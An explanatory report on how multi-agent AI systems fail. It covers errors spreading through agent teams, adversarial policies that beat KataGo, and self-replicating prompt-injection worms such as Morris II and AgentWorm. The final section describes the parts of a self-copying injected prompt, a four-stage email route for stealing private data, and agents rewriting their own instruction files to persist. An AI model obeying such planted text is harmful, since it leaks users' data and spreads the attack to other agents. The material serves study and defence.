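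The calculation assumes that a single uncaught error ruins the task, that no later agent repairs it, and that errors at different steps are independent. It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. In practice, a weak check tends to miss the same kind of error every time. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program by ChatDev that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, but running the same check twice may still catch only 60%.

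### Why voting fails when errors have a shared cause

A team can also have several agents answer the same question and take the majority's answer. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. But if the agents always err together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, and adding the two extra agents doesn't improve accuracy.

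Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. As a simple model, let all three give one shared answer with probability ρ and answer independently the rest of the time. Then ρ is the correlation between their errors, and the majority is wrong with probability

0.10ρ + 0.028(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the error rate is 6.4%. As with the trading agents that Ross and colleagues studied, adding agents doesn't remove the shared part, so the error rate would stay above 5%. The correlation in their study was close to one half, but it may be higher or lower for agents answering factual questions.

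Agents can make the same mistakes because they are copies of one model, because they are different models trained on similar data, or because they all read the same faulty document. Each set-up in the study by Cemri and colleagues used a single model for all the roles. A programmer agent and a reviewer agent that run on the same model probably miss many of the same errors.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors either in the task text that all the agents in a team read or in one agent's input. They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with the agents organised in six ways, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. Errors in the shared text lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input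 lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a shared cause, because an error in the common text also misleads more agents than an error given to one agent. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to give every agent a different false claim and compare the results. Still, the experiment shows that teams can often cope with one misinformed member but do badly when everyone has the same wrong information.

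The largest of the three models answered the most questions correctly without a planted error, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared text. The loss also depended on how the agents worked together. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages directly with one another, but only from 34% to 28% when they revised their work in rounds of feedback.

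### Experiments in which errors spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an error spread through teams of agents instead of being corrected. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the first agent in each team, then counted how many agents went on to repeat it or rely on it, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some teams with a reviewer.

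They describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious diseases. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

The product runs over all the agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from reading a message by an agent that holds it, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it within a round. The first part of the formula covers agents that already hold the error and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

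Hearing the same claim from several colleagues makes an agent more likely to accept it. For teams organised as a mesh, the best fit for β was 0.37, which means that one colleague with the error has a 37% chance of convincing an agent in a given round, and three have a 75% chance. In the model, the three count as independent sources, although all of them may be repeating the same original mistake. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so the agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it.

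Xie and colleagues use this model to derive a warning sign, which is that an error held by few agents will start to grow if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A), which is unrelated to the correlation ρ above, is the spectral radius of the network. It measures how strongly the network's connections feed messages back into it. In a team of five agents that all read one another's messages, ρ(A) is 4. With β at 0.37, βρ(A) is 1.48, far above any of the fitted values of δ. The test is less useful for an assembly line, because ρ(A) is zero in a strictly one-way chain. The test then predicts no growth, although an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

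How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks, all messages go through a central agent that directs the others. When Xie and colleagues gave the error to this central agent, it reached the whole team in both frameworks. When they gave it to one of the workers, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The central agent could filter a worker's error before it reached the others, but when the central agent itself was wrong, it passed the error to every worker.

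### An experiment in which errors faded

In the main experiment of *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked mistakes that language models made on their own, without planting any errors. They had chains of two or three agents write about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. An answer's hallucination score is the average of its claim scores, which range from 0 for well-supported claims to 1 for unsupported ones.

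In the chains of three agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while a separate measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Each agent corrected 35% of the unsupported claims it received from the previous one, weakened 19%, passed on 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Agents also deleted some claims, which lowers the hallucination score without adding anything correct, and they sometimes replaced or removed claims that had been right.

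The fall in the score overstates how much the agents corrected one another. Each model's average matches the average for its place in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went last in the chains of three. LLaMA-3-70B may simply make fewer unsupported claims by this measure. When the researchers tried all six orders, the final score ranged from 0.263 to 0.338, depending mainly on which model went last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last. By that comparison, a little more than half of the original drop of 0.15 came from revising earlier answers, and the rest came from the choice of the final model.

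It's also unclear whether the chain was an improvement overall. A single agent had a worse hallucination score than the chain (0.417) but slightly better accuracy (0.792). One that could look up documents scored 0.352 for hallucination and 0.815 for accuracy, so looking things up produced more accurate answers than adding two agents.

### Why the results differ

The agents in the two studies faced very different errors. A model that knows about photosynthesis can recognise a mistake in someone else's account of it. The other agents in the software team probably could not have known that a notice about a data source was out of date without checking the source itself or asking someone who knew.

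The notice also carried authority because it was part of the first agent's instructions. When Xie and colleagues planted false claims in messages instead, bare claims usually failed to reach the final result, but claims presented with authority, for example as company policy, reached it at least 85% of the time in five of the six frameworks.

Another difference is what agents do with earlier work. Jamshidi and colleagues had every agent write a complete new answer with the original question in view, so replacing a bad sentence was easy. In a software project, later agents build on earlier files and decisions, so correcting an early mistake may mean undoing a lot of work. Xie and colleagues call this consensus inertia, but their evidence for it is weak. They report that the error had affected an average of 1.0 rounds when they intervened at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at step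 6. That increase is almost inevitable with a later intervention, and it doesn't show how hard the error was to remove.

The studies also measure different things. Xie and colleagues follow one claim and count the agents that accept it. Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer, so the average can improve even if one false claim remains at the end. Yu and colleagues mostly count correct final answers, and that count may not change even if many agents accept a false claim.

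Together, the results suggest that a team reduces errors when later agents have an independent way of noticing them, and spreads errors when all its information comes from the same source. The experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this explanation, because when only one agent received false information, the others still had a correct copy of the task. A central agent with false information acts more like an error in the shared text, because all the other agents depend on it.

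### Checks and repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried to improve ChatDev without changing the underlying model. It originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25%). Clarifying the agents' roles and letting only the senior agent in a discussion end it raised this to 11 (34.4%). Another version, which sent work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with all the reviews, completed 13 (40.6%), so even the larger gain was only five tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the success rate rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

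Adding a dedicated checker doesn't always help. Cemri and colleagues gave an AG2 team 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, rewriting the instructions to include a verification step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the team into a problem solver, a programmer and a verifier raised accuracy only to 85.5%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, both changes improved accuracy by more than four points.

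They argue from such results that better models alone will not be enough, just as human organisations with capable staff can still fail catastrophically. Their data on open-source models partly support this. With the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 3 of 100 MetaGPT runs. MetaGPT did worse at verification, which was missing or incomplete in 51 of its runs, compared with 16 of ChatDev's.

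But the model matters too. When CodeLlama-7B, a much weaker model, did the same tasks in the same two frameworks, o1 found an average of about seven kinds of failure per run, compared with about two and a half for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A better agent may therefore be able to work around some of what looks like bad design. For example, a sufficiently capable programmer can notice that the program is finished without needing a formal rule.

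Xie and colleagues tested a filter that screens messages between agents without changing how the team is organised. It breaks each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends back claims that contradict it. In its strictest setting, the filter checks all the remaining claims against outside evidence. In less strict settings, it marks some or all of them as uncertain and passes them on. The filter kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. However, if it confirmed a false claim, it would then reject true claims that contradicted it.

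Checking every message can be expensive, so it would help to know which agent to fix. The agent with the worst output may only have received bad input from someone else. Yu and colleagues address this by measuring how strongly each agent reacts to a change in its input, and then multiplying these effects along every route through the team. If one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% arrives at the end of that route. The model then adds up the contributions of all the routes. In matrix form, the total is

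I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where W contains the effect of each agent on the next, Wᵏ covers all routes with k connections, and L is the length of the longest route.

This method predicted well which set-ups would be most sensitive to errors. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured results was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignores the steps in between. This method predicted the size of the effect much less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

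Even so, the model helped with repairs. Yu and colleagues disabled some of the agents' functions, which reduced the teams' accuracy to about 17%, and then restored only one agent's instructions. When they used the model to choose that agent, accuracy rose to about 31%, almost the 32% of the intact teams. In a separate test, the model identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose behaviour had changed most.

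### What a shared goal rules out

All these studies report errors, and none reports a conflict of interest between the agents. The developers had largely ruled out such conflict before the experiments began by giving the agents in each team a common task. ChatDev's original instructions even told the agents that they "share a common interest" in completing the customer's task. These studies therefore can't show whether errors are the main reason interacting AI systems fail, or how often agents with different owners would come into conflict.

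Agreement on goals is not enough to prevent failure, which answers one of the two test questions. The agents in these teams shared a goal, at least nominally, but the teams still failed often.

It is harder to establish whether the agents acted on the goal they had. In some ChatDev runs, the agent playing the chief product officer ended discussions before it had settled everything with the chief executive. Cemri and colleagues treat this as disobeying a role, but an agent that prioritized finishing quickly over the customer's wishes might have produced the same transcript. Readers also can't tell from a transcript whether an agent that withheld information was unable or unwilling to share it. However, the experts who read the first 150 transcripts had no fixed list of failures, so they could have added a category for agents openly working against one another. They didn't, which is some evidence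 that open conflict was rare in these teams.

The other test question is whether fully competent agents would have avoided the failures. They clearly would not have miscounted the quiz scores or misread the test output. But if nothing contradicted the outdated notice, even a fully competent agent might reasonably have believed it. In that case, neither smarter agents nor closer agreement on goals would have been enough without another source of information.

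Outside information can help even when nobody has planted an error. Yu and colleagues used their model to choose one agent in each team and gave that agent retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and the teams processed 16% more text. Giving the documents to every agent required far more text processing and, with the largest model, produced slightly worse answers.

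## A superhuman Go program beaten by weak opponents

Unlike agents that share a goal, players of the board game Go try to make each other fail, because one player's win is the other's loss. Programs have learned Go by playing against opponents that try to beat them, and the best programs normally play far better than any human. Yet in 2022, researchers used an opponent that loses to beginners to beat the strongest publicly available program in almost every game.

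The opponent followed an adversarial policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that researchers train to beat one fixed program, called the victim. The adversary wins by steering the game into positions that the victim misjudges, so it doesn't need to play well in general.

### Average and worst-case performance

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It breaks even against opponents that choose at random. Against an opponent that always plays paper, it loses half the games and wins a quarter, a net loss of 0.25 per game. Its average result can look fine for years if it never meets that opponent.

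Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. For two players with strategies π₁ and π₂ and expected payoffs u₁ and u₂, it is

½[max u₁(π₁′, π₂) − u₁(π₁, π₂)] + ½[max u₂(π₁, π₂′) − u₂(π₁, π₂)].

Each bracket is the amount one player could gain by switching to the best reply to the other's strategy. The total is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If both players choose rock half the time, as above, the total is 0.25. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses this measure, warns that tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs. A program may score well by exploiting its test opponents' quirks while being easy to exploit itself.

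In small games, a computer can work out the best reply to an opponent's strategy exactly. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for that, so researchers train an attacker and measure how well it does against the program. *NashPG* (2025) uses this method as a routine measurement for larger games. An attacker that wins proves the program has a weakness, but a loss doesn't prove the program has none, because the attacker may be bad.

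### Robots that won by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, meaning practice against copies or earlier versions of themselves and their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had needed. Keeping the victim fixed makes the attack much easier, because the attacker can learn the victim's reactions as it would any other part of the environment.

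The new blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and it still won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The researchers then "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the blocker with a constant, typical starting position.

| | Normal blocker's wins | Adversarial blocker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner sees the blocker** | 47% | 86% |
| **Runner doesn't see the blocker** | 78% | 1% |

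The runner normally does better when it can see its opponent, but against the adversary it did far better when it couldn't see it. This means the adversary won by affecting what the runner saw rather than by blocking its way. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, since blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time. The adversary had found particular poses that disrupted the runner.

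Further training against this adversary protected the runner from it, but the researchers repeated the attack and found another that worked, this time by physically interfering with the runner. The robots were clumsy by human standards, however, so more skill might have removed their weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked the Go program KataGo. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches ahead through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays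 better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

The attackers could feed any position into KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see the network's weights. They trained their adversary in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

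Their first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It took only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained a second adversary against the patched version. This one used a different method:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks lost.
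2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones form a closed ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it can't save the ring, and the adversary captures it.

KataGo could usually escape by capturing the small group inside the ring, a solution that even a player with a few months' experience might see. But for most of the game it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

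The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues put the compute used to train it at 14% of KataGo's, and a later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers this to about 10%. KataGo's results improved slowly as it searched more. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. When the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one with a billion, it chose a losing move in all five.

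But the adversary was a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. This is unusual because a player who beats a champion should also beat a novice.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest bot, which ran a version of KataGo. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone.

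### A weakness shared by other Go programs

Wang and colleagues tried the same adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). The rates are low, but a normal player of its strength would win almost no games. The adversary also still predicted its opponents' replies as if it were playing KataGo. Human players adapted the method better and used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, so the programs' failures are correlated.

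KataGo's developer, David Wu, argues that the ring itself causes the error. In a comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he writes that KataGo judges similar positions correctly when there is no large ring, and that editing a position to break the ring often removes the mistake. Whether the human victories justify the post's title depends on the meaning of "superhuman", because KataGo is superhuman on average but its worst play is worse than an amateur's.

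One suspected cause is self-play. If both copies misjudge rings, neither can exploit the other's mistake, so the training games seldom reveal it. Idealised forms of self-play are guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but the practical versions evidently are not.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small fraction of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

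*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's convolutional one. If the convolutional design had caused the blind spot, the new program shouldn't have had it.

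They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows the attackers' training compute as a share of the victim's and their win rates at three levels of search by the victim. A dash means the researchers reported no figure for that setting.

| Victim | Attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
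| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

All three defences failed, mostly to new versions of the same attack. The later rings differ in size, position and contents. These differences hardly matter to a human, but programs that had learned to handle one version did not reliably handle the next. The one new idea was the "gift", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to set up a recapture of one stone that a rule against repeating positions then forbids.

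The attacker used against the transformer took more than four times as much compute to train as its victim, because that figure includes the original adversary's training and the victim had received relatively little. The additional training alone took less compute than the victim's. Even without it, the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness, which leaves self-play or deep learning in general as possible causes.

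The defences did make attacks harder. No attacker in the table matched the original 97%, and the separately trained attacker almost stopped working when its victim searched more. After each round of training, the victim also won over 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced. Finding the attacks used 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so methods that find attacks with less compute could help defenders cover many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't need to train an attacker.

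However, greater resistance to attack may weaken a program's normal play. After the nine rounds, the defended program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from. Go doesn't force this trade-off in principle, since a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, but training time spent on strange positions is not available for normal ones.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

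KataGo is still very strong in normal play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match reported in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he had a two-stone head start in each game. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him saying "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". In the deciding game, Shin concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting, so his win doesn't show whether the current KataGo would still lose to the ring trick. But Shin needed two extra stones to win normally, while Pelrine could give an earlier version nine extra stones and still win with the trick.

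Results in other games are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents for the fighting game Street Fighter. Training an agent against a varied population of opponents generally made it harder to exploit than training it in a single-player setting. But a newly trained attacker eventually beat the agents from every training method more than half the time.

In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an agent called Solly learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play, using a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. In a small three-player version of the game, trained attackers won about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later versions. More training can therefore reduce exploitability, at least in a small game. Tests that use trained attackers can underestimate exploitability, though, because a better attacker might have won more.

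### Opposed goals and a flaw

The two test questions have the same answers for KataGo's defeats as for the case of an agent that tricks a gullible one. A fully competent KataGo would have captured the stones inside the ring, and an opponent that wanted KataGo to win would not have built the trap.

The defeats required both the flaw and the opposed goals. Every opponent KataGo has met since its release in 2019 wanted to beat it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness before them. The flaw did little harm until then because large rings seldom form in normal play. Exploiting it took an opponent with a reason to look for the flaw and the means to find it. Manheim calls this adversarial optimisation.

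The rules of Go fix the players' goals, so the only practical remedy is greater competence. A perfect player could not be exploited at all, because Go is a two-player game of pure opposition. This is not guaranteed in mixed-motive settings. Gleave and colleagues point out that in a collaborative activity such as driving, even the best policy may be exploitable. A self-driving car that always brakes to avoid a crash may be making the right choice each time, yet a pushy driver can exploit it by cutting in.

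### How closely deployed systems resemble KataGo

A board game arguably makes attacks unrealistically easy. Wang and colleagues' adversary played about a million training games against a target that never changed, and it lost only computing time when it lost a game. Someone attacking a trading program loses money on failed attempts, and someone practising against self-driving cars on public roads risks a crash. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can notice repeated attempts and block the account. Even 5% of the compute used to train a leading language model would also be more than most attackers could afford.

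The reply is weaker for systems that attackers can copy. Anyone can download an open-weight model and practise on it where its developer can't see the failed attempts. Gleave and colleagues also note that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a version and then freeze it, which gives attackers a fixed target. Practice on one system can also help against another, as when human players used what they had learned from KataGo to beat other programs. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) similarly reports that a language model trained against a fixed AI judge learned to give wrong answers that judges from other model families also accepted.

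In other ways, a Go program is easier to defend than most real applications. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, each game has a clear winner, and the victim already plays far better than any human. A language model accepts almost any text, which gives attackers many more options, including prompt injection.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that developers could update a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, so that it is no longer a fixed target. But developers freeze a tested system because any later change may introduce a new fault.

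## Harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent

When KataGo loses to the ring trick, the damage is limited to that game. An attack on a language-model agent can spread further because the agent may pass it on to other agents. If it does, the attacker needs to reach only one agent. Such an attack starts with text planted on purpose, unlike the accidental errors that spread through teams with a shared goal.

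### How data becomes a command

A language-model assistant reads everything as one sequence of text, including its developer's instructions, its owner's request and any emails or web pages it has opened. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will read it and mistake it for an instruction.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural feature of language models that developers can't simply fix, because instructions and data both reach the model as tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train models to prioritize instructions from the developer or owner over other text. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), models generally follow this ranking but remain vulnerable, and they give too much weight to instructions that come late in the text. So a model can often tell a command from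 a quotation, but not reliably enough to stop someone who can keep trying.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, describe what planted text needs in order to spread by itself. One part gets the model to put the text above its other instructions, another tells it to copy the whole text into its output, and a third sets a harmful task, such as collecting private data. If G is the model and p the planted text, the condition for spreading is that

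G(a + p + b) contains p

for most of the harmless texts a and b that might surround it. The output of one agent then carries the attack to the next. It can travel in an email, a file in shared memory or a chat message, as long as another agent reads it.

### Three demonstrations from 2024

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that could process images. The agents had different names and personalities but all ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5. In each round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and asked the other a question about it, and the other answered and kept the picture. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to pick it whatever the topic, and would produce harmful questions and answers when they saw it. They put this image in a single agent's album. After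 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents carried the image and behaved harmfully.

This was close to a best case for the attacker. The agents met at random and did little except exchange pictures. The outbreak was also a correlated failure, because the agents shared one model and an image that worked on one of them worked on nearly all.

Cohen and colleagues' demonstration used email assistants. They called it Morris II, after a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that spread across the early internet in 1988. The assistants look up old messages to help them write new ones, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attack goes through four stages:

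1. The attacker emails a user, whose assistant stores the message in its archive.
2. The user later asks for a draft, and the assistant retrieves the attacker's message along with other related ones.
3. The model follows the planted instructions. It copies them into the draft and adds private details from the user's other emails.
4. The user sends the email, and the recipient's assistant stores it.

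The researchers built their own assistant for the test and never attacked a real service. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the data set contained 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company whose emails became public. In at least one configuration, the attack reached about one new assistant for every five emails that an infected one generated. No recipient had to open an attachment or click a link, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the study showed such a worm is feasible, but that nobody had observed one spreading through public email.

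Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* tested attacks on teams of agents in which only the first agent reads outside documents. The others, such as a summariser and a writer, work on what the first one passes along. The paper compared planted text that told each agent to copy it with text that didn't. When every agent could see the whole message history, copying made the attack about three times as successful with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 14% more successful with GPT-4o. When agents saw only part of the history, attacks without copying rarely got past the second agent. Attacks with copying still worked, but their success rate was about 20% lower than with a full history.

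The version without copying did slightly better at stealing data in teams of more than three agents with a full message history. Stealing data required several agents to cooperate, since one had to read the data and another had to write code to send it out. Copying was probably a disadvantage here because it gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

The stronger model wasn't safer either, as the attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o had apparently ignored the planted text in 66% of its failed attacks, compared with only 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which more often garbled the text or did nothing. GPT-4o seems to have been better both at recognising an attack and at carrying one out. Both models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but these two abilities may well have opposing effects on safety in any model.

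Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents who met in random pairs and talked. After they overrode one agent's instructions, the infection reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in a town of 10, 6.3 in a town of 20 and about 11 in a town of 50. However, these agents recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and the planted text included instructions that raised its importance score. Without those instructions, the agents soon stopped recalling the text, and the infection died out.

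### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many agents each infected agent goes on to infect:

new infections per infected agent = contacts × chance of transmission.

Suppose an infected agent contacts eight healthy ones before somebody cleans it up. If each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the infection, the agent infects an average of 0.8 others. If the chance is 20%, the average is 1.6. The table shows the expected number of new infections in each generation, starting with 100 infected agents.

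| Generation | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 33 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 11 | 10,995 |

At 10%, the outbreak shrinks and ends after about 500 infections, including the original 100. At 20%, it grows until healthy agents become scarce. A defence that only halves the chance of transmission can therefore keep a very large incident small, though it can make almost no difference if each agent has a hundred contacts.

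As a rough example, if one in five Morris II emails infects a new assistant, an assistant that sends eight of them to different people before its owner notices will infect 1.6 others on average.

**Recovery** reduces the number of contacts an infected agent makes. Suppose the eight contacts came from two a day over four days. If owners take eight days to clean up an infected agent, it makes sixteen contacts, and even a 10% chance of transmission produces an average of 1.6 new infections. If they take two days, it makes four contacts, and a 20% chance produces an average of 0.8.

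Gu and colleagues put the same idea into a formula. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it is the one asking the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. Agents ask questions in half of the rounds, so

c(t+1) = (1 − γ)c(t) + ½βc(t)[1 − c(t)].

The first term counts the carriers that keep the image, and the second counts the healthy agents that receive it. Early on, when nearly all agents are healthy, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average. It therefore infects β/(2γ) others in total, and the outbreak dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Xie and colleagues' warning sign for errors in teams follows the same logic but uses the spectral radius of the network instead of the number of contacts.

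If β is larger than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If each carrier initially infects 1.6 others, that share is 37.5%. Only five of a carrier's eight contacts are then still healthy, and a 20% chance of infecting each produces one new infection on average, which replaces the carrier when it recovers. The time an outbreak needs grows only with the logarithm of the population. Gu and colleagues calculate that if transmission is certain and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

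In their simulation, agents recovered when newer pictures pushed the harmful one out of the album, so agents with longer memories recovered more slowly. The agents in Lee and Tiwari's town recovered similarly, when they stopped recalling the planted text. Developers usually want their agents to remember more, but this also makes outbreaks last longer.

**The shape of the network** affects whether an instruction spreads, even when the average number of contacts stays the same. Suppose 900 agents have four contacts each and 100 have 44, for an average of eight, and the chance of transmission to each contact is 10%. If the contacts are otherwise random, 55% of them lead to one of the 100 hubs, so an agent that has just been infected has on average 25 contacts besides the one that infected it. It therefore infects 2.5 others on average, enough for the outbreak to grow, whereas a calculation based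 on eight contacts would give only 0.8, too few to sustain it.

Such an outbreak may still die out if it starts with an ordinary agent, which has a 66% chance of infecting none of its four contacts. But once it reaches the hubs, it will probably grow. If defenders know which 100 agents are the hubs and fully protect them, each newly infected agent will infect fewer than 0.2 others on average.

### Do newer models and defences resist?

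Several later studies have repeated or extended the 2024 attacks. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reported that the Morris II method still worked on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* claims that its worm crosses between different agent frameworks without human help.

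Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests, reported in *AgentWorm*. They attacked OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI agent. By the project's own count, it had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, use messaging apps and edit its own instruction files, which it rereads at the start of every session. The attack gets an agent to add harmful text to those files. The agent then carries out the attacker's task whenever it restarts and passes the text to other agents it meets in shared chats.

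The researchers ran 450 trials with each of five models on a closed network. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent stored the text, carried out the task and passed the text on. Each trial allowed up to three attempts. The last column of the table multiplies the final success rate by five, the number of contacts the researchers assumed per round.

| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | New infections per round |
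|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

The choice of model clearly matters, and so does persistence, which nearly doubled the success rate against Kimi-K2.5. The attack worked in 82% of trials when it came as an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, 55% when it came as a direct message and 51% when it came through a web page. None of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the study doesn't show how well agents built on their models would resist.

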